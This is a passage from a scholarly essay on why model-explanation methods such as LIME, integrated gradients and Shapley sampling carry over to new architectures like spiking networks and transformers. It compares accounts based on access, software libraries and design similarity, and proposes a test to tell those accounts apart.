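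This would also make training by backpropagation impossible, so engineers replace the missing gradient with a surrogate, as *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) explains. The network still produces hard spikes on the forward pass, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve. With a logistic curve of steepness 10, the slope is about 2.35 for a unit 0.05 above its threshold and about 0.45 for one 0.3 below it. The true slope is zero in both cases.

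Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026), in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, tried older attribution methods on small spiking transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. They ran integrated gradients with the surrogate slopes. They also used occlusion and Shapley sampling, neither of which needs gradients. Shapley sampling estimates each patch's Shapley value by removing patches in random orders. Their own method, thermal integration, makes the spiking units and attention links of every patch random, restores them gradually, and credits each change in the output to the patch just restored.

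The table gives the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output it should equal. It also gives the area under the model's confidence curve as patches are blacked out, starting with the most important, and the average rank among ten methods on six such tests.

| Method | Gap in the sum | Blacking out patches (lower is better) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 24% | 0.196 | 6.61 |
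| Occlusion with black patches | – | 0.196 | 6.61 |
| Shapley sampling with black patches | almost 0 | 0.121 | 4.39 |
| Thermal integration | almost 0 | 0.168 | 3.33 |
| Random scores | – | 0.404 | – |

Integrated gradients lost the property that justified it, because surrogate slopes are generally not the gradient of any function. It still found influential patches about as well as occlusion and far better than chance. Shapley sampling kept its sum exact, but it scored well on this test partly because both the method and the test paint patches black. The second network that Sotero and colleagues trained had ordinary units in its feedforward layers but all-or-nothing attention links, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to spiking.

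Other papers on spiking networks differ on whether gradient-based methods can be used. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) says that methods like Grad-CAM "remain elusive for spiking systems" because they rely on gradients. But *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) computes gradient saliency for a spiking network that detects financial fraud, presumably with a surrogate gradient, since the true gradient would be useless. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) instead reads activations, measuring correlations between neurons in consecutive layers. Unlike ordinary activations, spikes require a choice about how to represent them over time. The outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0 contain the same number of spikes, so a probe trained on spike counts could not tell them apart.

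Black-box methods reached spiking neural networks later than the access explanation would suggest. In 2023, seven years after LIME, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues knew of only two major earlier works on explaining these networks (*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*). They did not compare their own method with LIME because applying LIME to spiking networks "is not trivial", and because a method that ignores the internals might miss the network's true behaviour. Part of the difficulty may be that LIME removes pieces of the input, and in a spiking network a missing spike can carry information. Nguyen and colleagues got better explanations when they gave missing spikes their own score. Another possible reason for the delay is that few people work on these networks.

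In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) ran SHAP on spiking networks that recognise handwritten digits. They compared it with their own method, which translates the whole network into logical formulas and searches for a set of pixels that guarantees the same answer, with no pixel that could be dropped without losing that guarantee. Their method never includes a completely irrelevant pixel, whereas SHAP can. It has a firm basis in causal theory but is very closely tied to one kind of network, since it requires every weight to be −1, 0 or 1. The networks they tested had a single hidden layer of at most 128 units.

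Similarity between designs therefore explains part of why methods carry over. Gradient methods work on many architectures partly because engineers train with gradients, and where true gradients are missing, these methods use whatever substitute the engineers chose. But similarity alone does not explain why occlusion and Shapley sampling ran on spiking transformers without a substitute; explaining that requires looking at what each method needs from the network.

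### Automatic differentiation and shared libraries

Software could have produced the same pattern. Frameworks such as PyTorch record the operations a network performs and compute gradients from them by the chain rule. If an engineer builds a new layer from operations the framework supports, gradient saliency runs on it without new mathematics. Programmers can also attach a short function to any layer to copy or replace its output, which is all that a probe or activation patching requires.

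Libraries build on these functions in different ways. NNsight and pyvene work on PyTorch models in general, and the user names the part of the model to read or change. TransformerLens gives attention heads, the residual stream and other parts the same names in every model it supports, which makes it easy to repeat an experiment on another transformer. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) provides complete methods for language models from the Hugging Face collection and uses NNsight to reach their activations.

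| Library | What a new model needs |
|---|---|
| NNsight | A PyTorch implementation. The user looks up the names of its parts. |
| pyvene | A PyTorch implementation and, for an unfamiliar type of model, a list matching component names to parts of the code. |
| TransformerLens | Code that fits the model to the library's common scheme, which assumes the parts of a transformer. |
| Interpreto | A Hugging Face language model of a supported type, with its tokenizer. To study activations, the user also chooses the layer at which to split the model. |

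Poché and colleagues tested Interpreto on more than 15 architectures, but they use "architecture" more narrowly than usual, counting BERT and Llama separately although both are transformers.

The best evidence that software helps explain which methods became standard comes from methods that need the same access. Guidotti and colleagues describe MES, a method from 2016, as similar to LIME. Both query any classifier and explain one prediction at a time. The survey lists public code for LIME but none for MES, and only LIME became a standard tool. Access cannot explain why Trepan did not become one, but software may help explain it. Public code is not enough, though. GoldenEye also works on any model and had public code, but it remained obscure. The survey lists no code for integrated gradients, but anyone with automatic differentiation can write it in a few lines.

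Access also affects which methods get into libraries. Interpreto offers ten attribution methods, of which four, including LIME and occlusion, need only queries and six use gradients. None refers to attention heads, although the library is meant for transformers. This may be because of the library's design, in which a method alters the input, runs the model or computes gradients, and combines the results into scores. A programmer who adds a method writes only the steps that differ, and methods that refer to particular components would not fit this scheme as easily. If libraries favour low-access methods and researchers use what is in the libraries, software is one of the ways in which access affects which methods stay in use. Software is a competing explanation only where it leads researchers to use some methods more than others with the same access requirements, or where it keeps a method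 tied to a particular structure in use, as TransformerLens may do for the analysis of attention heads.

### A fair test

A test could combine the 31 suitable methods in the survey by Guidotti and colleagues with the 81 rule extractors reviewed by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, for a total of roughly a hundred without duplicates. Nearly all the methods from the first survey predate the transformer, and the test would exclude any from the second review that don't.

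Two people would independently code each method from the description in its original paper alone, with the names and date removed. They would record the highest level of access the definition requires and any component it names. Separately, they would record whether the paper derives the method from a statistical or causal theory, and whether the authors published code. They would settle disagreements, such as the one about RxREN, before anyone collected data on later use. The coders should not be specialists, who would recognise famous methods even without the names.

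Citations are a poor measure of later use, because authors often cite Trepan without running it. A better measure is the number of papers, by people other than the inventors, that apply the method to an architecture introduced after it. The count should separate direct transfer from rebuilding. Use on the original architecture should be counted too, because if nobody ever used a method, there was no use to carry over. Methods should be compared with others of similar age for the same kind of data.

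| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Access | Structure-tied methods reach new architectures as often as low-access ones, with little extra work |
| Statistics | Among methods with equal access, improvised ones last as long as those with a statistical basis |
| Causal theory | Methods that change activations reach new architectures no more often than methods that only read them |
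| Selective memory | The advantage of low-access methods remains after forgotten methods are included |
| Similar designs | Low-access methods keep their advantage on dissimilar networks, such as spiking ones |
| Software | Low-access methods keep their advantage among methods with equally good code, and researchers use them on new architectures before libraries support them |

The sample contains hardly any methods that change activations, so testing the causal explanation would require a second list, perhaps from the 2024 survey of causal mediators by Mueller and colleagues, and a check of which methods on it carried over to later architectures. Also, if only ten of the hundred methods in the sample carried over, the data could support an estimate of one or two effects but not of all six. Matched pairs such as LIME and MES would help with this second problem.

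Researchers could avoid hindsight by classifying the methods published in 2026 now, according to the access they require, and counting their uses after the next major change of architecture. That would take years, and it would provide little evidence about the role of access if the next design is another variant of the transformer.
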